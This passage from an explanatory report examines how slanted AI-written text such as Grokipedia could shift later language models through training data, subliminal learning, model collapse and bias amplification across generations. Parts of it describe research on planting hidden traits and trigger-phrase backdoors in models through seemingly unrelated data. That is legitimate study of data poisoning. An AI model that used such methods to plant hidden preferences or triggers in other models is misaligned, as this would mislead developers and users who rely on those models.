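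This suggests that Grokipedia's English text would mostly affect answers in English, which is also the language with the most competing text. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and used mainly in one country. Grokipedia meets the first condition and may meet the second, because a single model writes it, but it does not meet the third. Each page therefore probably has less effect than a page of Chinese state media has on a model that knew little Chinese.

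The evidence on model size is mixed. Training on Grokipedia shifted the larger Qwen model less than the smaller one, relative to training on Wikipedia, and the difference is too big for variation between propositions to explain. But in the audits of commercial models, the larger ones showed the bigger difference between languages. Claude Opus gave the answer more favorable to China in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o did so 84% of the time and GPT-3.5 72.6%.

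These findings do not necessarily conflict. The two Qwen models received nearly the same articles, while commercial models of different sizes may also differ in their training data and post-training. A larger model may be less affected by a small amount of new text but absorb more from its original training set. That is a guess, because the Qwen experiment tested only two sizes. But developers can't assume that making a model bigger will remove a political lean.

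Post-training could weaken a lean from pretraining or hide it. The instruction training in the Llama 2 experiment did not remove the effect, but it was brief, in English, and meant only to teach the model to answer questions. The commercial models in the audits had been through much more extensive post-training and still gave different answers in Chinese and English. Those models are now old, but the researchers repeated the memorization, language and 37-country studies with the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026 and got similar results.

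A company's choices can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. The comparison can't separate the effect of post-training from that of differences in the two companies' pretraining data. It also doesn't show whether a company could correct a known lean, since neither set out to do that for the test.

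Training on other text can also weaken what a model has learned. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The trigger slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the documents containing it into the earlier training data. A broad political slant might fade faster than this trigger did, because ordinary text contradicts it directly, or more slowly, because many different articles support it.

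### Traits that pass through unrelated text

So far the slant has been in the text, where a careful reader could find it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure, which in its best-known form works as follows:

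1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it often says "cat".

If political leanings passed between models in this way, even Grokipedia's articles on chemistry or football could transmit them, and a filter for political content would not catch those articles.

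The main obstacle is that the effect works reliably only when the teacher and the student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats pushes the teacher's internal activations, the values it computes while processing text, in a particular direction. This changes what the teacher writes about animals and also, very slightly, which numbers it picks when it writes numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same push, and it then also acquires the preference for cats.

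In two experiments on the student, adding the learned direction to an untrained copy of the model reproduced much of the preference, and undoing the change in that direction removed over half of it. The number lists don't teach a different model to love cats, because the push that produces a love of cats in that model has different side effects on numbers. Pushing another model, OLMo, toward a trait made it worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen model with the same trait.

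Some later results made the effect look fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on using the same background instructions in testing as in training. "Wolf" appeared in about 50% of one student's answers when the instructions matched, but only about 20% when they identified the student as ChatGPT, compared with 9% before training.

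*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that LoRA is the cause. It argues that any restriction on how freely the model can change strengthens the effect, and that LoRA is just one such restriction. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the most restrictive form of LoRA named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all free to change. Penalties that discouraged large weight changes also strengthened the effect.

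The trait also passed to the student under full training when there were enough examples, though this took orders of magnitude more than a highly restricted form of LoRA needed. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Subliminal learning therefore isn't limited to LoRA, which matters because pretraining changes all the weights and uses enormous amounts of text. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different starting models.

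Both experiments on political text used LoRA. If restricted training makes a model more likely to generalize from what it reads to its behavior elsewhere, they may overstate what the same text would do in full pretraining. But the political text stated its message openly, and it is unclear whether the earlier finding about restricted training applies to such text.

A variant called phantom transfer more closely resembles training on an encyclopedia. A teacher model that favors something like Catholicism or the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests, and researchers remove every answer that appears to mention it. Student models trained on the remaining answers have picked up the preference, even when they started from a different model than the teacher. Later work, which Feng and colleagues summarize, found that those answers still contained subtle hints of the preference, and that people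 and language models could often identify them. These hints may explain why the preference passed between different models. An encyclopedia's choice of examples and adjectives could pass on a slant in a similar way, and only an attentive reader would notice.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that student models sometimes develop preferences similar, but not identical, to the teacher's. If political traits transfer the same way, a test for one specific opinion could miss a change in related ones.

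These findings have different implications for Grok than for other companies' models. Another developer's model normally has a different starting point, so it would pick up a political lean mainly from the content of Grokipedia's articles, including subtle hints. If SpaceXSI trained a new version of Grok from the same starting model that wrote the articles, subliminal learning could also occur, and even articles with no political content could pass on the lean. That effect would probably be much weaker if the company started from new random weights. The published experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favorite animal, and have not tested whether something as complex as a political outlook can pass through a chemistry article.

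## Model collapse and why it is not the same as slant

In the experiments with Grokipedia and Chinese state media, researchers trained a model on slanted text only once. If people publish that model's answers, later models may train on them, and the cycle can repeat for many generations. The best-known danger of this loop is model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy. Collapse has different causes and remedies from the spread of a slant, though people often confuse the two. Keeping plenty of human text in the training data largely prevents collapse but only dilutes a slant.

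### How rare facts disappear

A model learns from a finite sample of text, which can leave things out. Suppose one page in a collection of a million mentions the fall in poverty in Eldham. A model trains on the collection and writes a million new pages, mentioning each fact about as often as its training text did. On average, one new page will mention the fall in poverty, but there is a 37% chance that none will. In that case, a later model trained only on the new pages can't learn the fact or pass it on.

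Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens when each model reproduces the frequencies in its training text as well as a finite sample allows. For a rare item that occurs *m* times in the original text, the chance that it is still there after *k* rounds is about

1 − e^(−*m* × *g*ₖ),

where *g*₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − e^(−*g*) of the one before. The number of rounds an item survives is roughly proportional to how often it first occurred:

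| Mentions in the original text | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |

Widely known facts are therefore fairly safe even in this extreme loop, in which every model trains only on its predecessor's output. The loop puts obscure facts at risk, and these largely make up an encyclopedia with millions of articles.

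### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest mathematical case uses numbers instead of text. Draw *n* numbers from a bell curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw *n* numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean misses the true one by a random amount with variance σ²/*n*, and it always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The estimate is therefore too small on average:

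expected new variance = σ² − σ²/*n* = σ² × (1 − 1/*n*).

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the same factor for the first fit. In a loop that keeps no earlier data, it applies again in every round, so the expected variance after *k* rounds is σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ. With *n* = 100:

| Rounds | Expected variance, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
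| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 25 | 77.8% |
| 50 | 60.5% |

With 10,000 numbers per round, 50 rounds would remove only 0.5% of the variance.

The average understates the typical loss, because a few runs with a large variance pull it up. With *n* = 100, a typical run keeps only about 36% of its original variance after 50 rounds. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the estimate and keeps the *expected* variance constant, but Suresh and colleagues show that the variance in each individual run still shrinks toward zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that individual runs are what matter, since nobody can afford to train a long series of large language models many times and average the results.

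The center of the curve also shifts by a random amount each round. After 50 rounds with *n* = 100, it is typically about 0.63 of the original standard deviation from where it started, and it is equally likely to have moved in either direction.

### The first language-model experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on model collapse, published in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

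They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

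The text deteriorated badly. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced.

In a second version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, and performance fell only slightly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that even without any original data, the models' prediction error on real text rose, then fell a little and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

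The researchers probably made the collapse worse by generating text with beam search. This method looks for the most probable continuation under the model, so it leaves out unusual text more often than chance alone would. Penalizing repetition doubled the prediction error. The result soundly demonstrates that a language model can collapse, but it can't show how fast this would happen to a large model trained on the web.

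### Adding to the original text instead of replacing it

Because the old web is still there after a new model comes out, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two training loops in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. In one, each round's synthetic text replaced the previous training data. In the other, it was added to all the earlier data.

They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The error on the original kind of story rose from round to round when new text replaced the old, but stayed the same or fell when new text was added to the old. Because adding text also gives a model more to learn from, the researchers tried a purely synthetic dataset that grew just as fast. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories mattered. However, GPT-3.5 and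 GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this test was synthetic.

The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let *E* be the error after the first round. If data are replaced, the error after *n* rounds is *n* × *E*. If data accumulate, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64 × *E*. The reason is that round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the accumulated data. Its random errors shift the model by 1/*i* as much as they would alone, and squaring makes that 1/*i*².

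| Rounds | Error if data are replaced | Error with growing, purely synthetic data | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The proof assumes that every round adds the same amount of data, that nobody discards the original data, and that each round's errors are random and independent. The bound may not hold for every kind of model. When the team trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

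Turgeman and Tirer studied a more realistic loop, in which each round adds both real and synthetic data and the developer can't tell them apart. For a bell curve, any fixed share of new real data is enough for the estimates to converge on the truth, but the speed depends heavily on that share. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. At 90% synthetic it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10¹⁵ times. By that standard the web is still in the safer range, with AI text on about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl.

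The web is only roughly an accumulating loop, because removing duplicates and rewriting pages can leave the originals out of the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a loop in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them. In experiments the error appears to stabilize, but as of their 2025 paper nobody had proved that it must.

### A disputed term

Some of the disagreement about collapse is really about the word. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three broad groups:

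- The error on real data rises, whether slightly, catastrophically or without limit.
- The output changes shape. It may lose variety or rare cases, merge distinct kinds of data, or include things that never occurred in the original.
- Additional training data improves the model less than it should.

One face-generating model's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

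Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare data, at an unknown rate. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so the conclusion is not independent, though the reasoning is persuasive. Models have also kept improving as AI text has spread across the web, which is hard to reconcile with a catastrophic decline.

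The strongest opposing result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They show that even 1% synthetic data can set a limit on a model's accuracy that no amount of additional data removes, as long as the synthetic share stays the same. In the simplest version of their regression model, the remaining error is

*p*² × *D*,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *D* is the average squared gap between the synthetic source and reality. At 1%, that is one ten-thousandth of *D*. The limit is real but may be far too small to notice.

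This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, who found that a small share of real data is enough, but the two papers use different kinds of synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the synthetic data come from the model's own latest estimate, which improves as real data arrive. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic, which would include human-written propaganda, and the gap in their formula does not shrink.

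The result in *Strong Model Collapse* is therefore closer to slant than to the loss of variety. In the earlier dilution formula, a source that supplies a share *q* of the text and has a slant of *s* moves the average by *q* × *s* if everything else is balanced. The square of that shift is *q*² × *s*², which has the same form as the error in the paper. Collecting more of the same mixture won't reduce the shift.

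### Tests with realistic mixtures

In the largest test of mixed training data, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a language model with 7 billion weights to produce two main kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in a clear style like Wikipedia's or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords or outlines. They then measured how well the trained models predicted many kinds of English text.

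| Training text | Result compared with ordinary web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rewritten pages | No clear improvement |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data |
| Only textbook chapters | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbook chapters, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

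Kang and colleagues see signs of collapse in the results for textbooks but not for rewritten pages. A likely reason is that a rewritten page keeps much of the variety of its source, while a new textbook chapter contains mostly what the model tends to write. Grokipedia probably falls in between, because many of its articles are close to Wikipedia's and Grok draws on web sources for the rest.

Mixtures also did better in other experiments. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding original web text to synthetic text improved results for every rewriting format they tried. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) trained a small model on different proportions of human and synthetic text. The model's average score on six tests was slightly lower with only synthetic text (32.7) than with 25% synthetic text (33.6).

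These studies cover a single round of training, so they can't show what happens after ten. They suggest that a moderate amount of AI-written encyclopedia text is unlikely to damage a model's general abilities. None of the tests measured the text's political effect, which is a separate question.

### Variety and direction

The bell curve makes the difference between collapse and slant precise. A standard measure of the distance between two bell curves is

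distance² = (change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)².

Suppose the curve shows where articles about the minimum wage fall between left and right. A slant changes the mean, a loss of variety reduces the standard deviation, and either can happen without the other. If Grok moved every article the same distance to the right, the articles would be as varied as before. If it moved every article toward the average, they would become more alike without leaning further left or right overall.

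In the mathematics of collapse, the mean can also move, but only by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this random movement, not the loss of rare cases, makes the distance grow without limit in the *Nature* paper's theorem. Two loops that start from the same articles could end up on opposite sides. Suresh and colleagues give a similar example with a trait that 20% of the original data have. In a loop that replaces all its data, the trait has an 80% chance of eventually disappearing and a 20% chance of taking over completely. Its expected share stays at 20% throughout, so the process favors neither side.

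A slanted author pushes in the same direction in article after article, and the text can still be fluent, varied and accurate. In the LLMpedia experiment, openly political instructions changed the wording of articles but hardly affected their factual accuracy. Checks for the usual signs of collapse would therefore miss such a slant. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, proposes checking a collection for a narrow vocabulary, missing rare phrases and unusual predictability, and a well-written left-wing encyclopedia could get the same score on these checks as a well-written right-wing one.

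Some conditions that prevent collapse may help a slant last. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. A model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on synthetic data, as long as the data come from stable sources. Grokipedia's articles apparently didn't change between late April and September 2026, and an unchanging encyclopedia is stable in roughly this sense. It could pass the same slant to each new model without causing the random drift that leads to collapse.

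Variety can also disappear without any training. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, gave three chatbots from different companies a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly among positive, neutral and negative. In each round, the chatbots read a random half of the pool, wrote a sentence about Bitcoin's prospects and added it to the pool. After 60 rounds their answers were nearly identical, and the measured distance between them had fallen from about 20 to about 5. The distance would have fallen just as much whether they settled on optimism or pessimism. Chatbots that consult the same AI-written pages could converge similarly, although real searches draw on a much larger and more varied pool.

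### Where collapse and slant meet

A minority view is a rare case, so collapse can remove it. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss Eldham's minimum wage and only 10 of them defend the restaurant owners. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, that defense has an 18% chance of surviving 100 rounds in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. If it disappears, the remaining text will be more favorable to the wage increase, and a reader could reasonably call the result slanted.

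The direction of this effect depends on which view was rare. On another subject, the same process could remove a left-wing view, or one that belongs to neither side. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare cases often concern marginalized groups, which may already have few pages about them.

A slant can also make collapse more likely. If a slanted encyclopedia replaced enough other text to cut the mentions of a view from 100 to 10, the view's chance of surviving 100 rounds would fall from 86% to 18%. The view could then disappear by chance even though the encyclopedia had not removed it completely. Having many different authors should help, but Grokipedia has only one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that diversity among models reduces the narrowing of ideas.

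Press coverage that cites collapse as a danger of Grokipedia conflates collapse with slant. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* describes Grokipedia's softer wording on subjects such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, then warns that relying on AI-written text can also lead to model collapse. It does not explain that collapse has no particular political direction and so gives no reason, on its own, to expect later models to move toward Grokipedia's politics. It also describes GPT-5.2 as "learning" from Grokipedia, although the only evidence was that ChatGPT had cited the site, which is retrieval, not training. The article does quote Shumailov on the early loss of minority data, which is the real connection between the two problems.

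## When a lean grows, holds or fades across generations

A model that reproduced its training text in exact proportion would pass on a slant unchanged, apart from random variation. For the slant to grow without new slanted text, each model has to amplify what it learned. Nobody has tested this with Grokipedia over several generations, so the evidence comes from mathematics and from small experiments with news articles, biographies and images.

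### Why a model might exaggerate

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a set of photos of women who work in health care. Nothing in the photos shows whether the women are doctors or nurses, but two-thirds are labeled "nurse". A program that always picks the most likely label will label every new photo "nurse". If people post those labels online and the next program trains on them, the share of nurses rises above two-thirds. A program that picks labels at random in the proportions it learned will label two-thirds of the new photos "nurse", so the share will stay the same.

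A language model can preserve a lean in its training data or strengthen it, depending on how it chooses words. Suppose two-thirds of the pages about Eldham's minimum wage mention restaurant closures and one-third mention a fall in poverty. A model that samples words in proportion to their probability will mention each about as often as the pages do, but one that always picks the most likely next word may mention only the closures.

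Taori and Hashimoto also proved that the growth has a limit under certain conditions. Suppose that each round adds *m* new human examples and *k* model-made ones to all the earlier data, and that a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. However many rounds follow, the models' bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

(*m* + *k*) / *m* × δ.

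The limit depends on how much of the new data comes from models:

| Model output as a share of new data | Limit, as a multiple of one round's error |
|---|---|
| 24% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The first row matches the share of pages with AI text in the August 2026 crawl. At that share, if each model exaggerated by up to 2 percentage points, the total drift could never exceed 2.6 points.

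The proof assumes that new human text stays like the original. That would stop being true if people picked up a slant from chatbots and repeated it in their own writing. The proof also measures drift away from the human data, so it doesn't rule out a slant that was there from the start.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on three tasks. Feedback was stable in simple image classification but greatly increased gender bias when a model described who was doing what in a photo. When language models continued toxic prompts, toxicity and repetition grew each round, though much less when the models sampled their words than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

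### A political test with GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, measured political lean directly over ten generations. They started with 1,518 US news articles from 2012 to 2018, split equally among outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left, center and right. They trained GPT-2 on these articles and had it write an artificial set of the same size in 64-token blocks, as Shumailov and colleagues did with Wikipedia text. They then trained the next generation on that set. A classifier labeled each generated article as left, center or right.

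| Model | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training on the news articles | 46.8% |
| Generation 0, trained on the balanced human articles | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with a tenth of the human articles returned each round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier training text kept | 42.7% |

A balanced model would produce about 33% right-leaning articles. GPT-2 was well above that before the experiment began, and training on balanced news moved it further right. The right-leaning share then rose for six generations and leveled off. Center articles stayed at about 35%, so right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

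One of the original articles, from NBC News, explained why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration. Generation 0 wrote "illegal immigrants" where NBC had written "undocumented immigrants". By generation 4, the text praised a president as "a man of action" and credited Barack Obama with an order suspending entry from seven mostly Muslim countries.

By generation 10, the same article was mostly the words "the president" repeated. The classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning, but that score means little for such repetitive text. The results from the early generations, when most of the text was still readable, are more informative.

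Wang and colleagues also had GPT-2 generate text without random sampling to make the study easier to replicate, but Taori and Hashimoto's work suggests that this also encourages exaggeration. They seem to have run each setup only once, since eleven generations of six setups account for all 66 models in the study.

GPT-2 is also an old model, released by OpenAI in 2019, and a small one. The study apparently used the smallest version, which has about 124 million weights. The larger model in the Grokipedia experiment had over 250 times as many. The GPT-2 study shows that a political lean can grow through feedback, but it gives little idea of how fast that would happen in a current model. The direction of the lean probably reflects GPT-2's own training data, and most current chatbots start out left of center.

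The researchers tried three remedies. Training five times as long on each set, so that the model nearly memorized it, slowed the drift at first but later stopped working, and it made the text worse. Mixing some human-written articles back into the training data worked much better, as did keeping all the earlier text. Either one left the tenth generation less right-leaning than GPT-2 had been at the start.

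The paper nevertheless concludes that a lean can keep growing after a remedy has prevented model collapse. The main evidence is a second chain that started from center articles only, with a tenth of them added back each round. The text stayed readable, but the share of center articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Calling this amplification is questionable because all the human articles in that chain were center ones, so the model was moving toward its human training text and never went beyond it.

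### Growth without lost samples

Wang and colleagues used a simulation to show that a lean can grow without the chance losses that drive model collapse. They represented political position as a number from 0 to 1 and drew 100,000 numbers in each round, enough to make chance losses negligible. The "pretrained" model had learned from data averaging 0.6, and the new training data averaged 0.5.

With ordinary curve fitting, the model matched the new data and stayed there for all ten rounds. The researchers then gave more weight to numbers that were already likely under the current model. This time the average moved toward 0.6 and the curve narrowed.

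The rule itself explains the result. With very large samples, it multiplies the curve of the data by the curve of the model. After the first round both curves are the same, so each new curve is the square of the last, rescaled. The averages can be worked out exactly:

| Round | Average position |
|---|---|
| New training data | 0.500 |
| First fit | 0.571 |
| Second fit | 0.583 |
| Third fit | 0.591 |
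| Limit | 0.600 |

About 70% of the movement comes in the first fit, when a model with the old lean is fitted to balanced data. After that, the curve mostly gets narrower. The simulation shows that a lean can grow even without chance losses if training favors what a model is already likely to produce, but it doesn't show that real training works this way.

The researchers argue that a lean grows when the change in the weights that best reduces prediction errors also pushes the model further in its existing direction. Across the 66 models, the weights of 3,243 of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons were correlated with political lean, and the weights of 1,033 were correlated with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 363 that unrelated groups of those sizes would share by chance. This supports the view that lean and collapse are separate processes, although the correlations can't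 show which neurons cause either one.

### Biographies, salaries and images

Two studies from 2026 looked at gender instead of politics, with newer models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and 27,752 short professional biographies spread evenly over 28 occupations. They trained the model on the human biographies and then compared three procedures:

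- training it again and again on the same human text
- training a new copy each round on biographies that the previous round's model had written
- training the same model each round on biographies it had just written itself

To write each biography, the model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real one or saw three real examples first. To test for bias, the researchers had it choose a person's occupation from two options and compared its accuracy for men and women. The table gives the typical accuracy gap across occupations, in percentage points.

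| Training | Start | Next round | Highest | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| New copy, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New copy, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Same model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |

The gap grew in every chain that used model-written biographies, but not with human text alone. Much of the rise came in the first round, and growth did not steadily accelerate in any chain. In the last row the gap fell almost back to where it began, but by then the model scored 24.6% on the four-option questions of MMLU, no better than guessing. The gap may have shrunk because the model had stopped working properly.

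There were also large differences between occupations that can't be seen in the averages. In the chain that continued real openings with the same model, the model at first recognized male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and the gap grew to 43 points. For interior designers, the gap between men and women shrank from 30 points to 21.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round of the same-model chain with real openings supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. Their other indicator, how well the model predicts text, is less convincing because they measured it on each round's own training data. Model-written text is often easier to predict, so this score can improve while the model gets worse.

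Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, tested a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. In each round they mixed newly sampled human biographies with an equal amount of model-written ones. The instructions for writing them didn't mention gender. Over several rounds, the model's recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. In hiring, it increasingly favored Spanish candidates and chose fewer Arabic ones. These biases grew despite the new human text in every round, though Taori and Hashimoto's formula would still limit their growth.

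The same study found the opposite pattern in another model. When the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini once on a mixture that was half model-written and deliberately biased, its recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and its hiring choices shifted toward women. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's post-training had made the model sensitive to gender bias and that the new text strengthened this tendency. They didn't test that explanation, but the result shows that a model's existing tendencies can matter more than the direction of the text's bias.

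Work on images also suggests that bias doesn't always grow. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced the photos in two standard datasets with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They trained new models on each mixture and measured bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. Bias did not consistently rise with the share of generated pictures, and on some tasks it fell. Blurry generated faces may be part of the reason, since a model can't easily learn stereotypes about people whose features are unclear.

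The image study is weaker evidence about long chains than about mixtures. All the generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion, and the researchers did not retrain it on its own output. The study therefore tested the effect of a growing share of synthetic data, but not of repeated feedback.

### Drift toward a model's own assumptions

A chain of models may also lose the original text's slant and move toward something else. Cognitive scientists have long studied a similar process in human culture, called iterated learning, in which each person learns from the previous person's output. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* applies this idea to language models that write training examples for their successors.

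A small calculation shows how such a chain can forget its source. Suppose every model starts with the same assumption about the share of pages that oppose minimum wages, and gives this assumption as much weight as *v* pages of evidence. It then reads *n* pages by the previous model. Its new estimate is

(*v* × assumed share + *n* × share in the pages) / (*v* + *n*).

If each model writes in proportion to its estimate, the average distance between the chain and the assumption shrinks by a factor of *n* / (*v* + *n*) per round. Suppose the original pages are 80% opposed, and each model starts by assuming 50%:

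| Rounds | Share opposed, with *v* = 10 and *n* = 90 | Share opposed, with *v* = 10 and *n* = 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 79.7% |
| 20 | 54% | 79.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 78.5% |

The chain moves toward the models' own assumption, whatever the original pages contained. It gets there when each round uses little text, but with a lot of text it moves so slowly that the original slant would outlast any realistic number of generations.

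This process could make a lean grow or fade. If the models had assumed 95% opposition, the same chain would have moved further from balance. An observer might then blame the original pages for a change that came from the models.

It isn't obvious what the starting assumption would be for a real language model, because a model that starts pretraining with random weights has no political leanings. In most of these experiments, the researchers retrained a model that already had leanings, and those leanings worked like a starting assumption. A company's post-training could do the same for commercial models if the company repeats it in each generation.

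Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found that the human text also matters. They ran chains of 20 generations, choosing one of four small models (1 to 1.7 billion weights) at random for each generation. Each generation added new model output, and usually new human text, to a growing pool. The models' lean grew, shrank or switched sides depending on the political lean of the human text.

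Their results also suggest that some effects stay within one kind of text. When they trained models on a mixture of sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, the properties of one source had little influence on what the models wrote in the style of another. If this holds for political slant, Grokipedia would affect encyclopedia-style answers more than casual conversation. However, that part of the study measured quality and variety, not political slant.

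### A simple model of the loop

The following equation is only an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter:

next lean = *c* × *s* + *a* × *g* × current lean.

Here *s* is the encyclopedia's slant, *c* is the encyclopedia's share of the training text on a subject, and *a* is the share of other model output. The rest of the text is human, and its lean is set at zero. Models multiply the lean they learn by *g*, so they copy it exactly when *g* is 1 and exaggerate it by a fifth when *g* is 1.2.

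If *a* × *g* is below 1, the lean approaches a resting point where each generation has the same lean as the one before. Setting the next lean equal to the current one gives

resting point = *c* × *s* / (1 − *a* × *g*).

Two invented cases give very different results. For a widely covered subject, such as minimum wages in general, the encyclopedia supplies 1% of the text and other model output supplies 24%, with no exaggeration. For a thinly covered subject, such as Eldham, the encyclopedia supplies 20% and other model output supplies 50%, with *g* at 1.2. The table shows the lean as a share of the encyclopedia's own slant.

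| Generation | Widely covered subject | Thinly covered subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.46 |
| Resting point | 0.013 | 0.50 |

On the widely covered subject, feedback adds about a third to the encyclopedia's direct effect, and the resulting lean is too small for anyone to notice. On Eldham, the thinly covered subject, feedback multiplies the direct effect by 2.5, so models would end up with half the encyclopedia's slant even though it supplied only a fifth of the text.

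The 24% includes pages that a chatbot only polished, so the share of text carrying a model's political lean is probably lower. The other values for the thinly covered subject are guesses.

The lean grows without limit in this equation only if *a* × *g* is at least 1. If model output made up 24% of the text, each model would have to multiply the lean it learned by more than four. At 50%, it would have to double that lean.

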